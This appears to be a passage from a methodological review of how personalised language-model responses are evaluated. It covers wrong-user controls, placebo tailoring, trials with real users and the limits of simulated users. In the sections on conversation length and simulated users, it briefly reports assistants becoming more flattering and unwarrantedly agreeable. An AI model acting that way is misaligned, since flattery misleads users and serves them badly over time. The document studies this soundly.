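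In another test, the researchers trained a system with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. It reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as high as with training on users' own histories. When they then gave it the users' real histories, accuracy dropped to 76.1%. The system may have learned to use each borrowed history merely to identify the user, or it may have learned from what the borrowed articles were about; the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

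A smaller test on tagging films is a clear example of a general gain. On new users, the system was right 50.0% of the time with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a composite and 49.6% with a random user's. With the history masked, it was right 45.1% of the time. Having a history helped, but whose history it was made almost no difference. The test used a single training run and no separately trained baseline, so it may overstate even the benefit of having a history.

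On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history was barely better than a random user's, so there was almost no difference to investigate with stricter controls. For instance, the model chose the correct citation 67.1% of the time with the user's own history and 67.0% with a random user's.

Wrong histories can also disrupt the format of a response. When Romanova and colleagues supplied histories as plain text and had the model predict product ratings, its error rose from 0.75 without a history to 1.03 with the user's own and 1.57 with a random user's, mostly because it stopped giving a usable number. Someone who looked only at the errors might conclude that matching the history to the user had a large effect. In the main news experiment, at least 99.6% of the main system's outputs were valid categories in each condition in the table, so format cannot explain those results.

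### From news categories to advice

Categorising news is very different from giving open-ended advice. Each article has one correct category, and a user's usual topics are a good guide to it. A good explanation of lisinopril can be worded in many ways, and a topic that two users share may be what makes an adapted response useful to both.

Suppose we replace the nurse's profile with another nurse's. The explanation of lisinopril would hardly change, so the matching gain would be close to zero. This would show that the model had adapted to her occupation and to little else about her. Her profile would still have been useful, because knowing that she is a nurse improved the response. With a random user's profile as the control, the same response would have a clear matching gain.

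The right control depends on how specific the claim is. Swapping in a randomly chosen user's profile may be enough to show that a model benefits from knowing something about its users, provided that the adapted response also does better than the baseline. To show that the model has learned what one particular nurse prefers, researchers need to swap in the profile of another nurse who asks similar questions. If other nurses' profiles work just as well, the developer could ask one question about occupation and store nothing else, which would be better for privacy.

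### Replacing one record at a time

For each record in a user's profile, *Less Is Personal* looks for three records from other users that are similar in task, context, relevance to the question, length and, where available, date. The matching ignores what the person did in that context, because that is where individual preferences should appear. A suitable match for a journalist's headline about an interest-rate rise would be another journalist's headline for a similar article.

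Replacing a record with a matched one lowered quality to 99.1, on an index where the result with the user's own profile is 100. Using a random user's record lowered it to 98.5, and swapping the entire profile lowered it to 98.0. A more sensitive measure is how much the profile increases the log-probability of the text the user actually wrote. The increase was 0.041 per token with the user's own profile, 0.024 with a matched record and 0.005 with another user's entire profile. Replacing the user's own record with a closely matched one therefore removed about 40% of the gain.

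These results provide some evidence of adaptation to the individual beyond topic, though the differences in quality are small. Two features of the method could hide a larger effect. The rest of the profile still belonged to the user, and Romanova and colleagues found that replacing one or two of six articles changed accuracy by about half a point at most. The comparison also excluded the 12.5% of records that had no adequate match, and these may well include the most distinctive ones.

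*Less Is Personal* also reports human judgements. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of headlines and 200 pairs of reworded tweets, in random order. They could see the user's history but not which method had produced each text. They preferred the new method's output in 58.7% of comparisons overall, with ties in about 23%, and they agreed moderately with one another (kappa between 0.41 and 0.47). They preferred it slightly more often for matching the user's style than for faithfulness to the task.

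The competing outputs, however, came from PURPLE, another method for choosing records from the same user's history. The annotators' preference shows that the new method chooses records better, but not whether a stranger's matched records would have produced equally good headlines, because the annotators never saw such headlines. Showing them the matched control's headlines would have tested this directly, and the records needed to produce those headlines already existed.

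### Placebo tailoring

Replacing a profile changes both the substance of a response and the personal details it mentions. Health researchers developed placebo tailoring to change only the details. Each message appears to be written for its reader, but all readers get the same advice.

Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages*, randomly assigned 205 smokers to receive either a standard booklet about quitting or a highly personalised placebo. The placebo group rated the content more highly, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, 240 smokers received booklets with one of three levels of apparent tailoring. They rated the booklets more highly as the apparent tailoring increased, but there was only a trend for readiness to quit.

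Webb also sent some participants a letter beforehand to raise their expectations of the booklet. The letter improved their ratings and their readiness to quit. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, a later experiment with online health advice, suggests that making it clear that a message is personally tailored may strengthen its effect. In a comparison of language model responses, labelling only the adapted one "personalised for you" could therefore produce part of its lead, so both responses should carry the same label or none.

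We can easily make a placebo by adding "Since your doctor has just prescribed this for you" to the start of the baseline explanation of lisinopril and leaving the rest unchanged. If the teenager prefers this version to the plain baseline, the mention of personal details is responsible. If the teenager prefers the fully adapted response to the placebo, the changes to the explanation itself have probably helped. Spohn and colleagues used a similar prompt, which told a model to act as if it knew the user, but that model had no true details to mention.

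Such a placebo can still have value. The smokers who received one made more progress, and a worried teenager may read an explanation more carefully if it seems to be written for them. But if the placebo does as well as the adapted response, the developer can get the same benefit by using one or two details from the current conversation, without building a profile from earlier conversations.

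## Running side-by-side trials with real users

After choosing a baseline and controls, researchers must decide who will compare the responses, on which questions and by what measure. Kirk and colleagues had to make all of these decisions for their September 2025 experiment. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, had supplied their ratings and profiles in 2023.

### Who should judge

Only the teenager in the lisinopril example knows whether the gentle opening was reassuring or condescending. The paid annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to guess how users would feel, so their low opinion of adapted responses reflects what outsiders thought the users would like.

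Relying on the same users to return limits who can take part. Only about a third of the 1,500 people who supplied ratings in 2023 came back, although Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour. The returning group was similar to the original one in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but both groups were disproportionately young, white and highly educated. People who return for a second AI study may also be keener on AI than those who don't.

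A profile can go out of date before the trial starts. Kirk and colleagues therefore showed each participant the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023. 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, though 47% made some edits when invited to. Without this check, a poor result for the adapted models could have meant either that the adaptation had failed or that the participants had changed their minds.

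Users are not perfectly consistent judges either. In only about 69% of trials was the model that participants rated highest after their conversations also the one they ranked first. An annotator or automated judge is unlikely to predict a user's favourite more reliably than the user's own ratings do.

### Hiding which response is which

Kirk and colleagues changed the models' anonymous labels in every trial, so an opinion formed in one conversation would not carry over to the next. This hid the models' names but not their style, and 71% of participants agreed that they could tell the models apart.

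Participants may be able to tell the models apart without knowing which one has their information. The model with participants' profiles in its prompt seemed the least personalised to them, so most of them probably didn't know it had their information. Any trial can check this by asking participants which response was adapted. If they can identify it much more often than chance, their expectations may be influencing their verdicts.

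Users will be able to tell that some responses are adapted, for example when one opens with "As a nurse, you'll know". Researchers can't delete such phrases without changing the response under test, but they can report results separately for responses that mention personal details and those that don't.

Random placement matters even with human judges. The model in the rightmost of the four panels received 28.6% of first-place rankings, 3.6 points more than an even share, while each of the other positions received between 23% and 24%. The individually trained model led the pooled model by only 3.3 points in first-place rankings. If one of them had always appeared on the right, its position alone could have created or hidden a lead of that size.

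### Whose questions

A participant with no interest in blood pressure may judge two explanations of lisinopril carelessly, or simply choose the shorter one. Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own opening prompts within four broad domains:

- anything they liked
- something important to them or related to their values
- something controversial in their community, culture or country
- their emotional wellbeing

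Participants' ratings from 2023 covered the first three domains but not emotional wellbeing. People's preference for the trained models did not differ significantly between domains, which suggests that the benefit of training extended to a subject absent from the training data.

If researchers assign everyone the same question, such as one about lisinopril, each participant can also judge the responses adapted to the others, as a full grid requires. When participants choose their own questions, researchers can still run a wrong-user control, but they have to generate the control response during the session, using someone else's profile.

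### One response or a conversation

Comparing first responses is the cleanest test, but users can usually reply. A nurse who receives a beginner's explanation can write "I'm a nurse, skip the basics", which gives the baseline model much of the information in her profile. From then on, the comparison measures how much trouble the profile saved her. The adapted model's advantage might therefore shrink during a conversation.

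In this experiment, the individually trained model's advantage did not shrink over the conversation. After one response, the odds of picking it were 1.46 times those of picking the off-the-shelf model, and after the conversation, the odds of ranking it first were 1.70 times as high. But the conversations were short, with participants typically sending each model about three messages, and they talked to four assistants at once, which people don't normally do. Kirk and colleagues warn that in a brief trial people may reward traits, such as excessive agreement, that serve them badly over months of use.

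Longer trials also give the software more chances to fail. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and failing on the first response lowered a model's score by about 56 points out of 100. The pooled model failed more often than the others, which made the individually trained model look better by comparison.

| How the analysis treats failed responses | Individually trained model's lead over the pooled model, in rating points |
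|---|---|
| Ignores them | 4.0 |
| Adjusts for them statistically | 1.5 |
| Leaves out every trial in which any model failed | 0.7 |

Kirk and colleagues use the statistical adjustment for their main results, but show that the trained models beat the off-the-shelf model whichever method they use. The lead of individual over pooled training is much less certain. Most of the raw 4 points came from technical failures, and a lead of 0.7 points is probably too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Researchers should decide how to handle failures before they see the results, because here that decision affects the result more than individual training does.

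### Picks, ratings, prices and behaviour

Kirk and colleagues measured preference in several ways. Apart from the first picks, the figures below are relative to the off-the-shelf model.

| Measure | Individually trained | Pooled | Off-the-shelf | Profile in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first picks | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of a first-place ranking | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
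| Preference rating (0–100) | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.7 | +5.9 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Weekly price offered | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |
| Messages sent by the participant | +0.10 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.04 |

Ratings show how far one model leads another, which picks, rankings and win rates don't. People use the scale differently, but this matters less when everyone rates every model, as they did here, because the analysis can compare ratings from the same person.

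Asking people what they would pay is meant to make them weigh the benefit against something they value. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, between $0 and $10. The researchers told participants they would pick one model at random and compare the participant's bid for it with a fixed cost price. Anyone who had bid at least that price would get the subscription for it, and otherwise nothing would happen.

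Under these rules, your best strategy is to bid exactly what the subscription is worth to you. Suppose that is $4. If the price is $3, a bid of $4 gets you the subscription for $3, but if you bid $2 in the hope of a bargain, you don't get it. If the price is $6 and you bid $7, you pay $6 for a subscription worth only $4 to you.

However, Kirk and colleagues describe the payments as hypothetical, and they told participants afterwards that there were no subscriptions to buy. The average bid was $2.96. Participants who did better on test questions about what a bidder would pay tended to bid less, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what people would really spend. The differences between models stayed the same when Kirk and colleagues accounted for participants' understanding.

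Participants gave the highest rating and the highest price to the same model 72% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also recorded what participants did, including which model they replied to first and how much they wrote to each one. These behavioural measures agreed with stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time, while chance alone would give about 25% agreement with four models.

People's stated preferences could still be accurate. Someone may write more to a model because they enjoy talking to it, or because it misunderstood them and they have to explain again. Participants sent slightly more messages to the profile-in-prompt model than to the off-the-shelf model, although they liked the off-the-shelf model more. The instructions also told them to talk to each model enough to form an opinion, which would have made their behaviour more similar across models. Which assistant people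 return to the following week, when free to choose any of them, would be easier to interpret.

People can like an adapted response and still object to how the model learned to produce it, and a trial that records only which response they prefer would miss that objection. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six sources of personalisation for usefulness, comfort and respect for their control. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, sources that people supply deliberately, such as written preferences and ratings, averaged 74, while those that a system collects or infers without their active input averaged 53. Full chat history scored about 64, and facial expressions or eye movements captured by a camera scored about 36.

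### How much the individual training added

The individually trained model seems clearly better than the off-the-shelf model, but it led the pooled model only slightly on every row of the table. In trials where participants' first pick was either the individually trained or the pooled model, they chose the individually trained one about 53% of the time. After the conversations, participants had an estimated 51% chance of ranking it above the pooled model (95% interval 49% to 53%), compared with a 59% chance of ranking it above the off-the-shelf model.

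The differences in first picks (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons) and in price (10 cents) were both of borderline statistical significance. Without the pooled model, the experiment would have seemed to show that people benefit substantially from a model that knows their individual tastes.

Individual training might do better elsewhere, for several reasons. Participants had supplied an average of about 46 ratings each, which is not much data for learning a person's tastes. They had made these ratings two years earlier, on responses from 2023 models instructed to stay under 50 words. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, which may have changed what they wanted from the models. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that participants may have returned to similar topics, which the pooled model could already adapt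 to.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about putting profiles in prompts. Kirk and colleagues used Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the assistants most people use now, and they did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models, and say that their result is not a general case against it. Size alone did not help, since when both models were given a profile, participants rated the larger one 6 points lower.

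None of the four models used another participant's vectors. Adding that control would have shown whether the small remaining lead depended on having the right person's vectors or came from some other difference between the two training methods. The model was already trained, so the researchers would only have had to switch the user identifier.

### Judges who supply their own histories

A participant's choice of one response out of four doesn't show what was wrong with the others. In *Bespoke*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected much more detail from a much smaller group. They recruited 30 people and gave each a new Google account to use in daily life for three weeks. The participants searched the web and talked to Gemini about whatever interested them, which produced 2,153 search sessions and 717 chats. Participants removed personal information before handing over their histories.

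Each participant wrote five short questions, phrased as they normally would, and a fuller description of what they wanted from each answer. In an example from the public summary of *BESPOKE*, two people ask about the main differences between electric and hybrid vehicles. One wants to know about environmental impact and the other about driving performance, and they prefer different formats. An annotator who saw only the question could not tell which answer suited which person.

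For each question, Gemini wrote one response tailored to the need the participant had described and others tailored to different needs that someone asking the same question might have. The participant scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it met their need, its depth, tone and style of explanation, and wrote down their reasons. They then commented on successive drafts of an ideal response until one scored 5 on all four.

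The responses written for other needs are similar to a wrong-user control, but more precise. They come from the same model and address the same question, so a participant who scores them lower is probably reacting to the mismatch with their own need. They also stay on the same subject, whereas using a stranger's profile can change it altogether.

Kim and colleagues used these judgements to build an automated evaluator, which scored six search assistants with and without access to users' histories. For each question, the evaluator received the participant's description of their need and examples of their scores and comments. On 300 judgements it had not seen, its scores had an average correlation of 0.85 with the participants' own, compared with 0.46 for an evaluator given no personal information.

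According to this evaluator, all six assistants did better when they had the user's history. A fixed profile of the user raised their overall scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100, while a profile built for each question from the relevant sessions raised them by 7 to 12 points.

Scoring each criterion separately shows where the improvement came from. Without any history, the assistants already scored 75 to 81 for tone, which left limited room for improvement. They included only 8% to 22% of the facts in participants' ideal responses. With the best kind of profile, this rose to 19% to 31%, a large relative improvement, but the responses still left out most of what participants wanted to know.

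The result probably overstates how much history would help with ordinary questions. Participants wrote short questions assuming the assistant would work out the rest from their history, so history should matter for these questions. Participants also never judged the six assistants directly. The comparison relied on an evaluator that had learned from their reactions to Gemini's responses.

### Asking users what went wrong

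Fixed criteria only cover qualities that evaluators think of in advance. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found how much such criteria can miss when they tested MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. The tool infers a profile from papers that a researcher selects. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, which the researcher can edit or reject. It then writes the report, following the approved actions.

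Balepur and colleagues started with simulated users, whose profiles came from sets of published papers, and an automated judge. Given a profile, the judge chose the personalised actions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model proposed them. MyScholarQA's reports also scored higher on all five quality measures than those of ScholarQA, the tool it was built on. But both tools had received the same actions, so this comparison tested how well they carried out instructions, not whether personalisation was useful.

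Five researchers who tried an early version rated the personalised actions less favourably than the judge did, liking them about as often as the generic ones, around 60% of the time. All five preferred a personalised report to a generic one on their own questions, but coloured highlighting in the personalised reports may have revealed which was which.

For the main study, Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. They brought five papers and three questions of their own and thought aloud as they checked the profile, chose actions and read the reports. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged. One of the researchers then categorised the complaints in all 1,044 judgements and identified the nine most common kinds of error.

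| Part of the tool | What was wrong | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that did not fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A feature of some papers treated as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Too specific, so the report would leave out useful material | 43.8% |
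| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Unwanted style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an approved action ignored | 22.8% |

Several of these errors come from trying too hard to personalise. The profile line "You enumerate contributions" is accurate, but it also describes most computer scientists, so it doesn't help the tool adapt. Treating one paper as evidence of a lasting interest is worse, because it can affect every later report. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French.

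An automated judge can be misleading when an adaptation is too narrow. Suppose a researcher who has published on trivia questions asks for a survey of how to evaluate language models. A judge that has the researcher's profile may favour restricting the survey to trivia because that matches the profile very well. But the researcher already knows that literature and may have asked to learn about everything else.

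Balepur and colleagues say that their automated measures missed all nine errors. That seems a little too strong for actions that strayed from the question, because their earlier tests had found that 16% to 28% of personalised actions conflicted with the question, compared with 7% to 11% of generic ones. They had noticed this but went ahead, partly to see whether it would bother real users.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether automated judges could predict the complaints when told what to look for. For each kind of error, four judges received a definition, six examples and the same background information as the user, then had to say whether the user had liked or disliked each item. The test contained two liked items for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better. Changing the number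 of examples made little difference, and removing the definitions did not help. Balepur and colleagues accept that another prompt or a specially trained judge might succeed.

The evaluator in *Bespoke* did much better, but it had an easier task. It was given what the participant wanted from the question and their scores for other responses to it. Many of those responses addressed the wrong need, which should be easy to recognise. The judges of MyScholarQA had to distinguish items a user liked from one the same user disliked, and one of the two liked items in each set was the closest in style to the disliked one.

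Interviews have their own biases. One participant avoided complicated actions until the tool had shown that it "understood the basics", so the actions people choose partly reflect what they think a tool can do. When no text was highlighted for an action, some participants assumed that the report contained nothing relevant to it, but the highlighting may have failed. Participants also predicted that the tool would save them time, but Balepur and colleagues did not measure this. They recommend longer studies that record data such as time spent and citations opened.

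Studies with real users are still rare. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found only two in which the intended users tried the system and judged its output.

Their own interviews did not include a generic report, so we can't tell from the 73% satisfaction rate whether personalisation helped. Participants might have been satisfied just as often with a tool that ignored their papers. The interviewers could have tested this by giving each participant two unlabelled reports on the same question, one personalised and one generic, and asking them to choose one before explaining what was wrong with each. Either both reports or neither would have to include highlighting.

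## Using simulated users in place of people

With simulated users, a developer can test a change on hundreds of personas overnight. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a persona, sample one from a public collection, or build one from what a real person has disclosed.
2. Put the persona in a model's prompt and tell the model to act as that person. It either reads finished responses or talks to the assistants under test.
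3. Have it choose between the responses, rank them or fill in a rating form.
4. Repeat this for many personas and questions, then compute the adapted response's win rate.

In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built software that automates most of this. For each application, they picked 50 relevant personas from a public collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 played each persona in a conversation of up to eight turns, then filled in a form on whether it had reached its goal, how well the suggestions matched its preferences and its overall rating of the chatbot. In the test of a chatbot that recommends beauty products, personas who worked in salons gave lower ratings than those who wanted everyday care products, often because they needed professional supplies or ingredient details.

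Human judges found the conversations and ratings mostly consistent with the personas. But a model can portray a salon owner convincingly without giving the ratings a real one would, and Liu and colleagues leave the comparison with real people's ratings to future work.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a model on users' follow-up messages. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B played a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. It reacted to summaries by a smaller model, which learned from the reactions. Qwen3-8B then used the same persona to compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's on 256 new prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The trained model won over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200.

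### Why these tests can be circular

That 95% shows that the model learned to write in the style the persona describes. This is an achievement, because the model never saw the description and had to infer the style from the reactions. But the persona was invented, so the result can't show that the adaptation served anyone better.

The problem is more direct when the model being tested receives the simulated user's profile. Suppose the profile describes the teenager in the lisinopril example as "anxious, prefers gentle explanations". The model writes a gentle explanation, and the simulated teenager prefers it to the baseline. The real teenager might find it patronising, or might have been anxious only on the day they wrote the profile. If the profile is wrong, the response and the verdict will both be wrong in the same way, so the mistake won't lower the win rate.

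Let p be the persona text, rₚ the response written from it, b the baseline and F(p, r) the simulated user's estimate of how well response r fits the text. The test then measures

F(p, rₚ) − F(p, b)

whereas the benefit to the real user u is S(u, rₚ) − S(u, b). The two are equal only if the text captures everything about the person that matters to the comparison, and the model weighs it as the person would. In the MyScholarQA study, for instance, a judge with a researcher's profile strongly favoured personalised actions that real researchers liked only about as often as generic ones.

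A wrong-user control doesn't solve this. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined specialised models in proportions inferred from each persona's choices between pairs of outputs. The same language model, given the same persona description, made these choices and later judged the results. After 100 choices, the adapted models beat an equal mixture of the specialised models in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

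Shen and colleagues also took six pairs of personas and had each persona compare its own model with its partner's. Each preferred its own, which is a matching gain, but between the outputs and a written description. In a small human check, one of the researchers judged outputs while following two of the descriptions and showed the same pattern, which again tests whether the outputs follow the descriptions.

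Researchers can make the test less circular by giving the model under test and the simulated user different evidence about the same person. The model might receive the person's past conversations, for example, while the simulated user receives their answers to a questionnaire. The adapted response then has an advantage only if the conversations contain information that the questionnaire also reflects. Using a different model for the simulated user also helps, since two copies of one model will probably agree about what "casual" means even where people wouldn't. Researchers still need to check the simulated user's verdicts against the real person's.

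### A simulated copy of a human experiment

Kirk and colleagues could make that check because each of their simulated users represented a participant who had completed the same experiment. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of ideal AI behaviour and account of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In another, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations and then ranked the models. A third version, which started from the participant's real opening prompt, produced results similar to the second. The comparison covered 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

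To measure how closely two rankings agree, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of items and check whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, then for n items

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 if one of the rankings is random. Suppose a participant's order, from best to worst, is individually trained, pooled, off-the-shelf, profile-in-prompt, while the simulation's is pooled, off-the-shelf, individually trained, profile-in-prompt. Two of the six pairs are in a different order in the two rankings: the individually trained model with the pooled one, and the individually trained model with the off-the-shelf one. The other four are in the same order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

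| Measure | Simulation reading the participant's conversations | Simulation holding its own conversations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with participants' overall ranking of models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average tau with the participant's own ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Identified the participant's favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Ranked the model in first position best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
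| Ranked the model in last position best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

In the second and third rows, the participants' figures compare their rankings with their own ratings in the same trial.

The correlations in the first row compare the models' estimated strengths across all trials. They are very high, but each is based on only four models. The simulation that held its own conversations put all four in the right order. The simulation that read transcripts swapped the top two, which real participants had barely distinguished.

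The profile-in-prompt model came last in both versions, as it had with real people, even though it had some of the same information as the simulated users. Its short responses probably lowered its ranking, since real and simulated users preferred longer responses to a similar extent.

Agreement with individuals was much weaker. Without ties, a tau of 0.22 means that the simulation and the participant ordered about 61% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%. Random ordering would give 50%, and participants' own ratings matched their rankings on about 79% of pairs.

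Chance is also a low baseline. The odds of a first-place ranking imply that participants put the individually trained model first in about a third of trials. Picking that model every time, without looking at a persona, would have been right about as often as the simulation that held its own conversations. The simulation that read transcripts did better, at 40.1%, but it had also seen what the participant wrote to each model, which may have included thanks or complaints.

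### Right on average but wrong about individuals

A simulation can reproduce users' average preferences without using any information about individual users. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer response X and 40 prefer response Y. A simulation that ignores personas and chooses X at random 60% of the time will, on average, report the correct split, but it will agree with individual users only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a developer gave each user the response the simulation chose for them, about 52 users would get the one they prefer, compared with 60 if everyone received X.

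A simulation may record some users who prefer X as preferring Y, and a similar number of others the opposite way, so its mistakes about individuals cancel out in the average. The average can still be good enough to compare two systems across a whole population. But the gain from matching responses to individual users depends on whether, for example, a nurse and a teenager prefer different responses. A simulation that confuses their preferences can't measure that gain, even if it ranks the systems accurately overall.

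Position bias also mostly cancels out in the average. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was over six times as likely to rank a model best if that model's conversation came first in the prompt as if it came last. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so no model benefited consistently, but position still affected each verdict and probably explains some of the low agreement. Researchers can reduce the effect by repeating each judgement in several orders. With four responses, four orders can put every response in every position once.

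### Simulated users hold different conversations

An automated judge scored the messages of real and simulated users from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait | Real participants | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Flattery and unwarranted agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
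| Repeating the wording of the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |

People wrote informally, often in fragments and with mistakes, while GPT-4o's messages were long and polished. GPT-4o also tended to repeat the persona, which is a particular problem for tests of personalisation. If a simulated nurse begins "As a nurse who values concise answers", the baseline model receives much of her profile and can adapt to it too. A simulated conversation can therefore understate the benefit of a profile, even though a shared persona text tends to exaggerate it.

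Simulated users also tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as remote work or universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users resembled one another much more closely than real participants did, so 500 of them provide less variety than 500 real people would.

In response, the assistants were more flattering, more specific and much more opinionated with simulated users than with real participants. With real participants, more flattery from either side in one turn tended to be followed by more flattery from the other in the next. With simulated users, the model instead became less flattering after the user flattered it. A developer testing with simulated users could therefore get the wrong answer about whether an adapted model becomes too agreeable over a long conversation.

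Kirk and colleagues say their method is common but fairly simple, and that better simulators already exist. For researchers who use the simple method, they recommend randomising the order of responses, starting conversations from current news and calibrating the simulated user's style against real messages.

### Results depend on how the model learns the persona

Personas often state a user's age, gender or occupation outright. A deployed assistant may have only the user's name or past conversations, and this difference can change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) conveyed the same age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the developer's instructions or the user's message. The other two used a past conversation, either real or generated by a language model.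 The models answered 1,666 questions, including whether the user should see a doctor and what salary they should receive.

The persona described the user who was asking the question, so this experiment concerns how models adapt their responses, not how they act as users. Overall, the answers under different cues correlated strongly, at 0.91 to 0.96. Conclusions about particular groups were much less stable. Weeber and colleagues looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and an attribute:

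- A name in the developer's instructions produced a difference in 1 combination.
- A real past conversation produced one in 9.
- An explicit statement in the user's message produced one in 20.

On one set of medical questions, models advised older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. Real conversations made no significant difference in 15 combinations, but in 12 of those, at least one other cue did. On two tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed when explicit statements replaced past conversations as the cue.

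Weeber and colleagues did not control the topics of the past conversations, which may explain some of the variation. They also tested older models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. Even so, a test that states the persona explicitly may overstate how much an assistant adapts when it has to infer the same facts. Wording probably matters for simulated users too. Weeber and colleagues cite a finding by Lutz and colleagues that the way a prompt describes a group strongly affects how stereotyped a simulation is and how well it matches real survey answers. Researchers should therefore try several cues, including the one their assistant will actually have, and report whether the result holds for all of them.

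### Better simulators

Newer models imitate users better, but their imitations are still easy to tell apart from real users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. Each simulator pursued the same goals as the real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters.

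Let P(c) and Q(c) be the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, and let M(c) be the average of the two. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c)/M(c)]

The measure is 0 if the shares are identical and rises when simulators miss common behaviours or add ones that real users rarely show. A comparison between the real users and other real users with similar goals provides a reference point.

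| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Mixing simulators tended to help when they behaved differently from each other. Still, the best mixture for coding was about eight times as far from the real users as other real users were, and the best mixture for writing was about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b did well on writing for such a small model, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

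When simulating users for coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors, but it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and added too many greetings and thanks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a similar finding for GPT-4o.

Only 1% of the simulated user's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. According to the 2026 paper, such cooperative users create an "easy mode" in which assistants seem more capable than they are.

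These comparisons show whether simulated users, as a group, resemble real users. Mehri and colleagues gave the simulators goals but no personas, so their results can't show whether a simulator can stand in for a particular person.

Another way to assess a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether real people prefer the result. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with 283 participants. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%.

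Adding personas to the role-playing simulator closed only part of the gap between it and the simulator trained on real messages. The personas described manners, such as impatience, rather than particular individuals. On an automated benchmark, training with the simplest role-playing simulator gave a win rate of 55.4% over the original assistant, compared with 61.3% for the version with personas and 68.4% for the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger model for role-playing helped little, but a larger simulator trained on real messages raised the win rate to 75.0%.

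Hong and colleagues also used real messages, but retrieved them during the conversation. Their simulator searches 135,915 follow-up messages for replies to similar responses in similar conversations. It then gives the model three varied examples of how people write, in addition to a description of the user.

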